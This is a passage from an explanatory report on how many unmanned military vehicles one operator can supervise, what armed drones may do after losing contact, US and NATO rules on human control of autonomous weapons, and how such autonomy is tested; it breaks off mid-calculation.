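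| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait in the queue | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 12 seconds | 6.7 |
| 5 | 52% | 18 seconds | 6.0 |
| 6 | 61% | 25 seconds | 5.4 |
| 7 | 69% | 34 seconds | 4.8 |
| 9 | 83% | 57 seconds | 3.8 |

With five vehicles, the formula gives a limit of six, so one operator can supervise all five. With six vehicles, the limit is only 5.4, so six is too many. Random timing alone therefore lowers the limit from nine to five, even if the operator never misses anything. A designer who measures waiting with four vehicles and uses the result in the formula to justify nine will greatly overestimate the limit.

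### Why five is still an upper limit

Cummings and Mitchell present even the revised figure as an upper bound, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person will manage. One reason is that vehicles tend to need help at the same time. The queueing model treats each vehicle's problems as independent, but a squall over the strait would blind every camera at once. If five vehicles need help at the same moment, the last waits two minutes, and with nine the wait rises to four.

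Moving attention also takes time. If an alert about the helicopter's fuel interrupts an operator who is working out whether a trawler's crew is really fishing, the operator must drop that problem and recall where the helicopter is, what it was doing and which tasks are still open. Cummings and Mitchell call this *cognitive reorientation*. They could not measure it separately because their software recorded when participants selected a vehicle, not when they had understood the situation.

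The largest delay in their experiment came from problems that nobody noticed. Twelve people, nine of them military, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. They did a 30-minute session with seven events that required replanning and another with thirteen. Each person had one of four decision aids, so three people tried each:

- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
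- a timeline that also highlighted coming busy periods and recommended changes
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

On average, a drone waited 35 seconds in the queue, 82 seconds while the operator worked on its problem, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. Typically, a participant forgot to fire and left the drone circling, or let it fly into a threat area. The researchers inferred unawareness from inactivity, so a participant silently studying the screen would have counted as unaware, which may inflate the figures for unnoticed problems.

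For the busy session, including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent. The cut was smallest with the software that fired unless vetoed, so operators still waited a good deal even when they had little to do by hand. The timeline with recommendations did worst. Its users became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods that the software had predicted, lost track of what the drones were doing, and then faced several difficult replans at once. By the revised formula, they were already beyond their limit with four drones. Three people per aid is too few to rank the designs with confidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that more help lets one person supervise more vehicles.

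### Where performance fell in simulators

In a Tomahawk missile experiment reported in 2004, Cummings and Guerlain looked for the limit by increasing operators' workload until they failed. In the simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles already in flight towards urgent new targets. They had 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and a new target appeared every two or four minutes. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves.

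The experimenters measured workload and awareness without stopping the action by sending questions through a chat window, which Navy ships already used for messages, as Cummings explains in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective performance measures and knew less about the situation, a result that Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report at both tempos. The experiment tested no numbers between 12 and 16, so the limit for this task lay somewhere above 12 and no higher than 16. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar decline at 17 aircraft, compared with 10 or 11.

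The experiment also supported the rule of thumb that performance drops once people are busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the queueing table, an operator supervising seven vehicles is busy 69 percent of the time. The rule and the revised formula give slightly different answers, and a cautious designer would use the lower one.

Sixteen missiles are not comparable with sixteen drones, because a missile never has to return or refuel and flies too fast to allow much discussion. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the Tomahawk result with other simulator studies and grouped them by what the software did. People managed one drone when they navigated it without help, and two with an autopilot or automatic alerts. They managed four or five when software helped with navigation and proposed mission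 decisions for approval, and eight to twelve only when software took over navigation entirely or acted unless someone vetoed it.

The Tomahawk operators, at the top of that range, still had to approve mission decisions. They could supervise so many vehicles because they did no navigation. That is encouraging for anyone who wants one person to supervise several armed vehicles while still requiring that person's consent to fire.

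But the trend is rough. The reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, the studies involved different tasks, and most of them counted control as "effective" if expert observers found it acceptable. Some of the same studies also found drawbacks to automating more. In experiments with up to four drones, management by consent gave better performance and awareness than management by exception. In another set of experiments, people supervising strike drones became so used to correct proposals that they accepted wrong ones too, and the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets.

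A person may also be able to manage more vehicles than are worth assigning to them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a model of strike drones that added up the costs of fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. The total cost was lowest with two to four drones, and performance fell markedly beyond about five.

NATO's HFM-170 research group collected fifteen demonstrations between 2008 and 2011, which produced similar numbers. In a German demonstration, the commander of a simulated transport helicopter directed three reconnaissance drones by giving them tasks, such as scouting a route, instead of waypoints. The commander also had to run the helicopter mission, which took up some of the time allotted to drones in the formula. In an American demonstration, participants using the RoboLeader agent found fewer targets and had poorer awareness with eight robots than with four.

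### Predicting the effect of a new design

Fan-out gives a single number and doesn't reveal what happens as a team approaches it. It also can't tell a designer whether the money for a better camera would be better spent on a better planner. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, published in 2009, tried to answer such questions by simulating the operator as well as the vehicles. Their model has four parts, each a set of probabilities taken from records of people at work:

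- how a vehicle's state changes while the operator attends to it
- how its state changes while it is left alone
- how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle
- which vehicle the operator chooses, given the state of them all.

The first two are more detailed versions of interaction time and neglect time, and the others describe how operators allocate their attention, which the basic formula leaves out. The simulation draws a switching time at random from the records and lets all the vehicles run for that long. It then picks a vehicle, simulates an interaction, releases the vehicle and repeats these steps until the mission ends. The researchers ran it 5,000 times for each estimate.

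The records came from a study in which 64 people directed two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it blew up. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a US city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting imagery. Sixteen people worked without help. Another sixteen had an aid that suggested cities, sixteen had robots that chose their own next destination after 15 seconds unless overruled, and sixteen had both.

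People collected more objects as the team grew from two robots to six, but eight robots brought no significant further gain. Losses also rose from two robots to four, and again from four to six. A designer who looked only at the objects collected would miss that larger teams were causing more losses well before the gains levelled off.

Crandall and his co-authors built the model from the records of the sixteen people who worked without help, then edited those records to predict the other groups' results. For the city-finding aid, they shortened the searches, because a separate test had shown that the aid saved about five seconds on each one. For the self-directing robots, they replaced idle waits of more than 15 seconds with journeys back into the building. They also corrected each forecast for the model's errors in reproducing the original group's results.

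The model made 24 predictions, covering objects and losses for three designs and four team sizes, and 22 fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals of the observed results. This is good, though the intervals were fairly wide because each group had only sixteen people. The model predicted too few losses among pairs of self-directing robots and too many objects for teams of four with both aids. Its predictions for designs with both aids were too optimistic at every team size. Crandall and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the self-directing robots too much, but they did not test this. The model assumes that people behave as they did before the change, so it cannot account for people paying less attention once the robots seem to be working well.

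Such a model lets designers compare designs before anyone builds them. It predicted that both aids together would raise the score by 16 percent with two robots and 59 percent with eight. Counting each lost robot as twice as expensive, to allow for the added equipment, reduced those gains to 9 and 36 percent. But the model covers only independent vehicles that the operator handles one at a time. The vehicles in the minelayer search share out tasks among themselves, so what one does changes what the others need.

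*Dynamic Operator Overload* (2014) describes a later model that tracked operators' eye movements and the time left before each drone entered a hazard, and predicted when the operator was about to fail. Alerts given at those moments halved the damage to the drones. A fixed ratio of vehicles to operators has to be low enough for the worst few minutes of a mission. Warnings like these might allow a slightly higher ratio, provided the operator can still act on them.

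### Supervising a swarm as one object

All these calculations assume that each extra vehicle adds to the operator's work. In a *swarm*, vehicles coordinate among themselves and the operator gives orders to the group. An order such as "search this bay" takes the same time to give whether the group has four drones or forty. The formula then applies to groups rather than individual vehicles, so an operator with a fan-out of five could in principle supervise five groups of twenty, or a hundred drones.

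The saving shrinks when members of the swarm need individual attention. Suppose each of a hundred drones sends the operator one question an hour, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. Answering them all takes 3,000 seconds an hour, or 83 percent of the operator's time, not counting the time spent giving the swarm orders. At one question per drone every ten hours, the load falls to 8 percent. The size of a swarm that one person can supervise therefore depends more on how often its members need a decision than on how the operator commands it.

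Designers can make those questions rare by building more reliable vehicles or by no longer having the vehicles send them, and the operator's display looks the same either way. The software has to summarise a swarm to keep it readable, perhaps as a shape on the map with a figure for the area searched. If the display shows 95 percent coverage, the operator cannot tell whether the missing 5 percent is scattered over open water or is the one inlet where a minelayer could hide. A drone with a faulty compass barely shifts the average position of a swarm of forty, and one that has misclassified a fishing boat as a hostile vessel may not appear in the summary. The operator still controls where the swarm goes and what it is for, but no longer sees most of the decisions its drones make.

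So a swarm ratio suits searching, where other drones can make up for one drone's mistake. It is poorly suited to attacking, because each strike is a separate decision about a separate target. If the navy requires consent for every shot, the supervisor must again handle the vehicles one at a time during that part of the mission.

The best-documented large trial was the final field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in 2021. One "swarm commander" directed about a hundred air and ground robots at an Army training site, mostly by calling prepared tactics. Researchers from Oregon State University estimated the commander's workload throughout and found that it frequently crossed the threshold for overload, though the commander still completed the missions. The trial shows that one trained person can deploy a hundred robots, but a large team prepared and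 maintained them, and a commander who is often overloaded has little spare capacity to handle unexpected events.

### Ratios in recent trials and in combat

Reports of mass drone attacks often give the number launched, which does not indicate how many drones each person supervised. On 1 June 2025, in one of the most ambitious launches of the war, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones hidden in trucks and released near the airfields. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, a supervisory ratio of one to one.

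Software that coordinates several drones has also been used in combat, on a smaller scale. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used a system from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times. A typical attack used three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs, which coordinated with each other to determine when to strike. The attack took a crew of three (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) and would have taken nine people without the software. The operator handled three drones, but the crew as a whole had one drone per person. The software still cut the crew by two thirds, and because it did so in a war where both sides jam radio links, this is stronger evidence than a higher ratio of drones to people on a test range.

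Much higher figures come from demonstrations. Swarmer had tested its software with 25 drones, and in January 2026 Chinese state television reported that a single soldier could control a swarm of more than 200. The Chinese figure is hard to compare with the Ukrainian one without knowing how many decisions the soldier made and how many drones went astray.

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 describe one person launching or commanding tens or hundreds of drones in trials, but mostly between one and a few in combat. Armed forces have reasons to keep their best results secret, so actual practice may be further ahead.

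### Choosing a ratio

A designer could settle the ratio for the minelayer search as follows.

1. *Fix the standard.* Decide how far each vehicle's performance may slip, and how long it may wait in that condition before the delay does harm. A drone circling over open sea can wait for minutes, but one approaching forbidden airspace cannot.
2. *Measure neglect and interaction times* with typical operators in the hardest part of the mission, since averages over a whole day hide the busy spells.
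3. *Calculate the basic fan-out* and rule out anything above it.
4. *Measure waiting* with the intended number of vehicles, counting problems that the operator failed to notice, and calculate again.
5. *Stage a bad moment.* Have every vehicle call for help at once, and check that the last in the queue can wait that long.
6. *Try one vehicle fewer and one more.* If the larger team finds no more boats but loses more vehicles, or if the operator is busy more than 70 percent of the time, choose the smaller.
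7. *Decide how to shed load*, for instance by sending a vehicle home or passing it to a colleague.

Suppose that during the day each vehicle runs for 240 seconds between 30-second interventions. One operator can then supervise four vehicles comfortably. At dusk the cameras work less well, so each vehicle runs for only 90 seconds before it needs help, and then waits 15 seconds for it. Fan-out drops to 90/(30 + 15) + 1 = 3. That is one vehicle too few for this fleet, so the navy needs a second operator for the evening or a plan to bring one vehicle in.

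During operations, delays are the first sign that one person is supervising too many vehicles. The queue no longer empties between busy periods, vehicles circle after finishing their tasks, and messages from the command go unanswered. Operators may also concentrate on one or two vehicles and forget the rest, or approve proposals faster than anyone could read them. Fast approvals are easy to misread because they keep the queue short and make the operator look efficient.

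Too little work can be as harmful as too much. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency also reduce an operator's awareness when the workload is low, and that the operator can then take anywhere from seconds to minutes to notice a problem. The signs are a slow response to the first alert after a quiet hour and an inability to say what a vehicle is doing without looking it up. Giving that operator more vehicles would fill the time, but could overload them when three suspicious boats appeared at once. Shorter watches carry less risk, as does useful work that the operator can stop immediately, such as checking the afternoon's photographs.

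## Planning for lost contact and assigning responsibility

A vehicle that has lost its link may never get an answer from its operator, whereas one waiting in the operator's queue eventually will. The link is most likely to fail when the vehicle most needs an answer, because enemies jam radio where they expect an attack. Draper and colleagues described the resulting dilemma in 2006, in an introductory chapter by John Reising and Robert Taylor. They argued that an unmanned aircraft needs autonomy so that sunspots or jamming do not stop it from completing its mission within its rules of engagement. Their example of such a rule was that the aircraft may use force only if the operator authorises it.

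When an armed drone is jammed, human control over its attacks conflicts with its ability to continue the mission. If the operator must approve a shot when it is fired, jamming ends the attack. If the operator may approve it earlier, the drone can continue, but it acts on a judgement that nobody can update. Better software does not remove this conflict, because the issue is what the drone is allowed to do rather than how well it can do it. Someone has to decide before launch which permissions remain valid after contact is lost.

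Lost contact is easier to handle in a crewed aircraft because the pilots can decide what to do, while an unmanned aircraft has only its orders to follow. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines two F-35 fighters that lose contact with headquarters on their way to attack a fortified site with long-range missiles. The pilots weigh fuel, threats and the risk to bystanders, then adjust their route and go ahead. They could also have turned back at any point before releasing the missiles.

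### What a vehicle can do without its operator

*Returning* is the usual default, and it keeps the vehicle out of trouble when it works as planned. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout drone helicopter lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have flown back to its airfield, but a software fault sent it about 23 miles in another direction, into restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control from a second station. A year earlier, a crewed American fighter had shot down a US Reaper drone over northern Afghanistan after the drone's operators lost control of it and it headed for the border.

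Even a faultless return has drawbacks. An enemy who knows that every vehicle goes home when jammed can end the search by switching on a jammer. The vehicles' tracks may also lead the enemy to the ship, and the ship may have moved since the vehicles left.

*Waiting* suits short breaks in contact. A fixed-wing drone circles, or a robot boat holds its position, until the signal returns. Both burn fuel while they wait, and a slow boat with nobody aboard is easy to steal. In 2022, Iranian vessels twice seized unarmed US Navy sail drones and released them after American warships intervened.

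The vehicle could also *continue a harmless task*, such as photographing a suspect from a distance, though the ship would receive the pictures late. Whether the task stays harmless depends on where the vehicle goes. Even an unarmed robot boat can cause a diplomatic incident if it follows a suspect into a neighbouring state's waters.

The riskiest choice is to *continue an authorised task* that has serious consequences, such as an attack that a person approved before contact was lost. This gets the most done, but the facts behind the approval may change. If the navy then learns that the suspect boat is carrying refugees, it cannot tell the drone.

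A sensible plan uses several of these responses in turn. The vehicle can wait first, since many breaks in contact last only seconds, then carry on with something harmless for a limited time, and then go home.

### An order that outlasts the link

An order written before launch can specify which permissions remain valid if contact is lost, for how long and in what area. Management by exception needs special care because it counts an operator's silence as agreement, and an operator who has lost contact cannot object. Unless the order cancels permissions of this kind when the link fails, jamming the link has the same effect as approving everything the software proposes.

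A rough calculation can help in choosing how long a permission lasts. Suppose that news which would make the operator withdraw a permission arrives at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that it has arrived within *t* hours is then

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/10).

After 90 minutes, that chance is 14 percent. The navy might accept this for following a boat at a distance, because following the wrong one mostly wastes fuel. For firing a shot, it might accept no more than 1 percent, which the formula reaches after six minutes. The rate of news used here is invented, and a real one would be hard to estimate, but the same rate gives very different time limits for tasks that do different amounts of harm.

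For the robot boat in the minelayer search, the order might look like this.

| Question | Order |
|---|---|
| When does the link count as lost? | After 60 seconds without a valid message from the ship |
| What may the boat still do? | Follow and photograph its current suspect from at least 500 metres, and avoid collisions |
| What must it stop doing? | Approaching other vessels, and anything else that depends on the operator's approval or veto |
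| For how long? | Until 90 minutes after the last message, 18:00 or the fuel reserve, whichever comes first |
| Where? | Only west of a line on the chart, well short of the neighbouring state's waters |
| What then? | Go to a meeting point near the ship |
| What happens when contact returns? | Report first, and resume cancelled activities only when the operator confirms them |

### The robot boat loses contact

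At 16:00 the boat is watching the stopped suspect, 30 kilometres from the meeting point, with 93 litres of fuel. Jamming cuts the link. At the same moment the suspect starts moving east at 10 kilometres an hour, directly away from the meeting point. At 16:01 the boat treats the link as lost, cancels its planned inspection of another trawler, and stays with the suspect.

Three limits could now end the pursuit. The 90-minute limit expires at 17:30. The suspect started 10 kilometres short of the line on the chart, so it will cross that line at 17:00.

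The fuel limit takes more working out. Following the suspect burns 20 litres an hour. The trip back burns 40 litres an hour at 30 kilometres an hour, or 1.33 litres per kilometre, and the rule that each vehicle keeps a fifth extra raises this to 1.6. After *t* hours, the boat has 93 − 20*t* litres left and is 30 + 10*t* kilometres from the meeting point. It has to turn back when

93 − 20*t* = 1.6 × (30 + 10*t*),

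which gives *t* = 1.25 hours, or 17:15. A planner that forgot that the trip back was getting longer would allow 2.25 hours. By then the boat would have 48 litres for a journey that needs 70, and would run dry on the way.

The boat reaches the line on the chart first, at 17:00. It takes a last photograph, records the suspect's course and turns back with 73 litres of fuel left. At 17:40, halfway to the meeting point, it regains contact and sends its track, its pictures and the reason it broke off. It keeps heading for the meeting point while the operator reviews them.

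The order was also useful to the operator during the break in contact. The operator had a copy on the laptop and so knew that the boat would not be following anyone after 17:30 and could arrange for the fixed-wing drone to take over. Without it, the operator would have had to guess what the boat was doing.

Regaining contact also carries risk. Draper and colleagues describe the transfer of control over an unmanned vehicle as one of the most complex and risky phases of its operation. They advise that the people taking over should understand the situation at least as well as those handing over, and that planners should prepare and check the procedure beforehand. After a lost link, nobody can brief the operator, who has to rely on the boat's log instead, so the order puts the report before any new task.

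Because of the limits, nobody watched the suspect for 40 minutes. It could have gone 6.7 kilometres in any direction in that time, so the search now covers about 140 square kilometres. The commander who approved the line is responsible for losing track of the suspect, and may well think that was worth accepting to avoid trouble at the border. If the boat had crossed the line, responsibility would fall first on the people who built and tested it.

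### Jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have faced the same problem thousands of times with armed drones. A small attack drone often loses its radio link in the last part of its flight, when it drops low behind trees or buildings and comes within range of the jammers protecting the target. Both armies have turned to fibre-optic cables and to software that takes over near the end of the flight. Most commonly, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software keeps it in view and steers towards it even if the pilot's video feed never returns.

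Published figures suggest that autonomous navigation has a large benefit. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. A month later, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a think tank in Washington, wrote that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At those rates, the software reduces the average number of drones needed per hit from between five and ten to fewer than two.

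These figures do not come from a controlled comparison. Crews may have given the better drones to the better pilots or used them on easier targets. The figures are also well over a year old, in a war where each side keeps adapting to the other's equipment. Most importantly for the question of limits, a success rate does not measure how often the software hit something other than the target the pilot chose.

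Less is known about drones that look for targets themselves. Schraagen cites a 2023 *New Scientist* report that Ukraine was using the Saker Scout drone to find and attack military objects autonomously, which the magazine called the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". The drone reportedly recognises 64 types of object, but that number does not measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. Schraagen also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who argues that war destroys the plentiful data and stable judgements that AI depends on.

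The radio link remains important despite autonomy. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that winning an algorithmic war requires dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum. People also still fight by remote control. Visser describes a remotely operated Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun that held back Russian troops for several months.

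In assigning responsibility, how recently a human made the decision matters more than whether software steered the drone. A pilot who selects a tank seconds before the link fails has just decided on that particular target, even though the pilot can no longer call off the attack. A commander who sends a drone to search for tanks all afternoon has decided only on a type of target and an area.

### What US policy requires

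American policy draws a similar distinction. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, the drone that finishes its approach to the pilot's chosen tank is semi-autonomous, and the drone that searches all afternoon is autonomous.

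The directive's main requirements are as follows.

- *Human judgement.* Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not fix that level or require a person to approve each shot.
- *Limits of time and place.* The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.
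- *Testing.* The armed services must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- *Lawful use.* People who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, a duty that Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, notes the revision kept.
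- *Senior review.* Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it falls under an exemption. The exemptions include some supervised defences of crewed ships and bases against incoming attacks.

Under the second requirement, a jammed weapon that reaches its limit of time or place has to stop, because it cannot get further input. The original 2012 version of the directive also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would not choose and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive listed jamming and "spoofing" (false signals) among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

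Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A service that wanted a drone to search for and attack minelayers while out of contact could therefore apply to build one, though the directive is often mistaken for a ban.

The rules are under revision. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and warned that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The deadline fell on 3 September, and any new text would replace the 2023 wording. CSIS wants the revision to treat the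 whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would matter for lost contact, because software at headquarters may have chosen the target long before the drone took off.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, though committee approval alone does not make it law. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, which such rules would govern. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes guidance issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

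### Meaningful human control

Outside the United States, the debate mostly uses the phrase *meaningful human control*, a contested requirement that people keep real influence over the use of force and responsibility for it. Schraagen separates three questions that the phrase combines: what people should control, which people should control it, and for what purpose. A state that wants an operator to approve every shot and a state that wants hundreds of planners to agree on the targets beforehand can both support meaningful human control without agreeing on what a jammed drone should do.

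The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports on four years of work by a research group. It distinguishes real-time control from control exercised beforehand, control by one person from control spread among many, and direct from indirect control. The robot boat's lost-link order is an example of control exercised beforehand by several people. The report sets out 17 methods for keeping control, ranging from design practices to training and measures of how well operators understand the situation. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes a "bowtie" model that relates the person and machine to the organisations and societies around them.

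The group insists that no single solution fits every system and that control needs attention throughout a system's life. This advice is useful to a designer who might otherwise treat an approval button as the whole of human control, but less useful to a commander who has to decide at short notice whether a drone may keep its permission to fire if the link fails. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper that builds on the group's work, lists resilience and legality among its reasons for involving people. In a lost-contact plan, these two can conflict, because a resilient weapon keeps working without its operator, who may be the person best placed to notice that an attack has become unlawful.

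International law has no specific answer yet. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that states had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for international talks, which take place mainly under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the convention's members told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty.

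New rules have wide support, but not from some of the main military powers. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. A year later the United States also voted against a follow-up resolution. The UN Secretary-General had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force when the review conference opened.

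### Whether earlier control is still control

Schraagen holds that a vehicle operating without real-time control still makes its choices within limits that people set before activating it. Schraagen also suggests that operating this way could be desirable in some circumstances, such as underwater or when a vehicle has to keep silent.

The robot boat case supports this view. Everything the boat did between 16:01 and 17:40 followed from an order that people had considered and approved. The operator could not have stopped it, but it was doing what the navy wanted, and the worst result was a lost suspect.

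Suppose an armed drone takes the boat's place, with an order allowing it to sink the suspect vessel if it sees the crew drop a mine. At 16:20 the ship learns that refugees are aboard the vessel. At 16:40 the drone correctly identifies a mine going over the side, and fires. Schraagen relies on testing to expose mismatches between intention and behaviour, but there is no mismatch here, because the drone does what the commander intended at launch. The commander would have intended something different after 16:20, but no test could have included the news before it arrived.

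The philosopher Linda Eggert, whose objection Schraagen was answering, focuses on the moment of action. A person may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the machine still picks the individuals, and it may not be clear why it chose one over another. Eggert also argues, in Schraagen's summary, that human control helps with responsibility mainly because it lets us treat a wrongful harm as something a person had the power to prevent but failed to.

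Eggert's argument fits the lost-contact case closely. The operator aboard the ship knew about the refugees but could do nothing, so blaming the operator would be unjust. The failure, if there was one, came earlier, when a commander allowed the permission to fire to remain in force even if the link was lost. Any blame therefore moves from the operator to the commander.

Eggert goes further and suggests that control strong enough to support responsibility may leave no room for autonomy in weapons. That is harder to accept because it seems to rule out ordinary missiles as well. Schraagen cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who warns that strictly requiring full awareness of the target area and a quick way to abort would rule out whole classes of precision-guided weapons. Armed forces might then kill more civilians with cruder ones. But a drone watching a boat differs from a missile flying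 towards a building. The people in either may change within an hour, but the boat may also have moved or be in use for something else.

In 2019, Cummings treated fixed targets differently from moving and newly discovered ones. If a target is fixed, well mapped and within the rules of engagement, a weapon such as a Tomahawk missile can attack it without an operator controlling the final stage. For moving and newly discovered targets, Cummings preferred *certification*, because an operator who is tired, short of time and flooded with information, as the Patriot crews were, is a poor safeguard. The weapon's makers and buyers would have to prove through rigorous testing that it performs better than people in similar circumstances, and protect it against cyberattack.

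Certification would address the worry about whether the armed drone can tell a mine from a lobster pot without help, but it would not give the drone any information about the refugees. A drone that identifies minelayers better than a hurried operator may be a safer choice than asking that operator. Once the link has failed, however, nobody can be asked, and the alternative to relying on the drone's judgement is to make no attack. Outperforming a hurried operator does not show that attacking is better than turning back.

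Cummings's case is much stronger where holding fire is dangerous. If a missile is approaching the ship and jamming has cut off every operator who could approve a defence, a certified anti-missile weapon may save the crew by firing without approval. There is also little risk from stale information, because later news is unlikely to change the decision to shoot the missile down.

For the minelayer search, these arguments favour keeping the permission to follow and photograph when contact is lost, but cancelling the permission to fire. The navy could reasonably extend the permission to fire for a few minutes at most if a person had already selected the target and nothing about it was likely to change. This exception is similar to the 2012 directive's requirement for semi-autonomous weapons, with a time limit added.

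Responsibility can then rest with whoever made each decision. Draper and colleagues accept that people delegate some responsibility to capable machines, but hold that authority and accountability for the delegation stay with humans. The commander who approves the lost-link order is responsible for which permissions the vehicle keeps and for how long. The manufacturer and the service that bought the vehicle are responsible for showing that it follows such an order under jamming. The operator is responsible for what happened before contact was lost and, after a fair chance to read the log, for what happens when contact returns.

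This division still leaves commanders exposed. Schraagen describes a coalition commander who must decide whether to use an AI system that another country developed. The experts confirm that it passed its tests, but the commander does not know whether the tests resembled the battle at hand and has no time to find out. Cummings would place the burden of proving the system's safety on the industry and the armed services instead of the commander. That seems right for defects the commander could not have discovered, but the commander still chooses where to send the system and which permissions it keeps if it loses contact.

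## Testing whether the autonomy can be relied on

Tests help a commander like the one in Schraagen's example only if they give evidence that a vehicle does its task, stays within its limits, and hands over to a person or stops safely when it cannot do the task within those limits.

Good results on one claim are weak evidence for the others. A robot boat might find every minelayer by cutting across the paths of ferries, or it might stay within its limits only because it hardly moves. The claim about handing over is the easiest to neglect, because a vehicle that works well seldom has to do it. Testers have to create the need by cutting the link, covering the camera or simulating a failing engine. They also have to write down beforehand what counts as a failure. Otherwise, if a boat gives up a pursuit at dusk, the team can choose afterwards whether to record a failed search or a sensible precaution.

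### From simulation to service

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes developmental testing, which gives engineers feedback on a design before production, from operational testing, which checks whether the system works in realistic conditions. An autonomous vehicle typically goes through four stages that cover both kinds of testing.

In *simulation*, the vehicle, the sea and the other boats are all software. A team can run thousands of searches overnight, including near-collisions that nobody would stage with real crews. Simulation is good for finding faults in the software's logic and for testing rare combinations of wind, traffic and low fuel. It cannot reveal problems caused by anything its programmers left out. If they did not model drifting nets, for example, the tests will not show a net fouling the boat's propeller. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote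 in its report for fiscal 2024 that testers must combine digital models with live data to check and update the models.

In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the vehicle's real computer and controls run on a bench while a simulator supplies their sensor signals. This exposes timing and communication problems, such as a planner sending a command in a form the engine controller rejects. The waves and camera images still come from the simulator, so anything it leaves out is also missing from this test.

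*Range trials* test the whole vehicle in real water or air, with a real operator. They reveal problems caused by glare, salt, radio interference and operator confusion. But they are slow, and the range's safety rules can prevent the behaviour being tested. In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that US ranges confined unmanned vehicles to areas drawn around a scripted path. Leaving the path often ended the test, and in many cases the range's termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. This could happen even if the vehicle had found a better route. Missile ranges had a more flexible method, which calculates the danger to people from the ways a system can move and fail, but the Board found that nobody could model autonomous behaviour well enough to use it.

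The Board wanted testers to predict the vehicle's decision before each trial and state their confidence, much as IBM's Watson computer did with its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* After the trial, they would compare the prediction with the actual decision. Even a successful trial can show that testers do not yet understand how the vehicle chooses, for example if the robot boat passes a trawler safely but on the side nobody expected.

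In *monitored service*, the vehicle does real work with reduced authority while people stand ready to step in. Only this stage includes situations that no one thought to test. But mistakes have real consequences, and when people intervene, they cannot see what the vehicle would have done next. For example, an operator who takes over 50 metres from a buoy cannot know whether the boat would have turned at 40 metres.

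### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot boat completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

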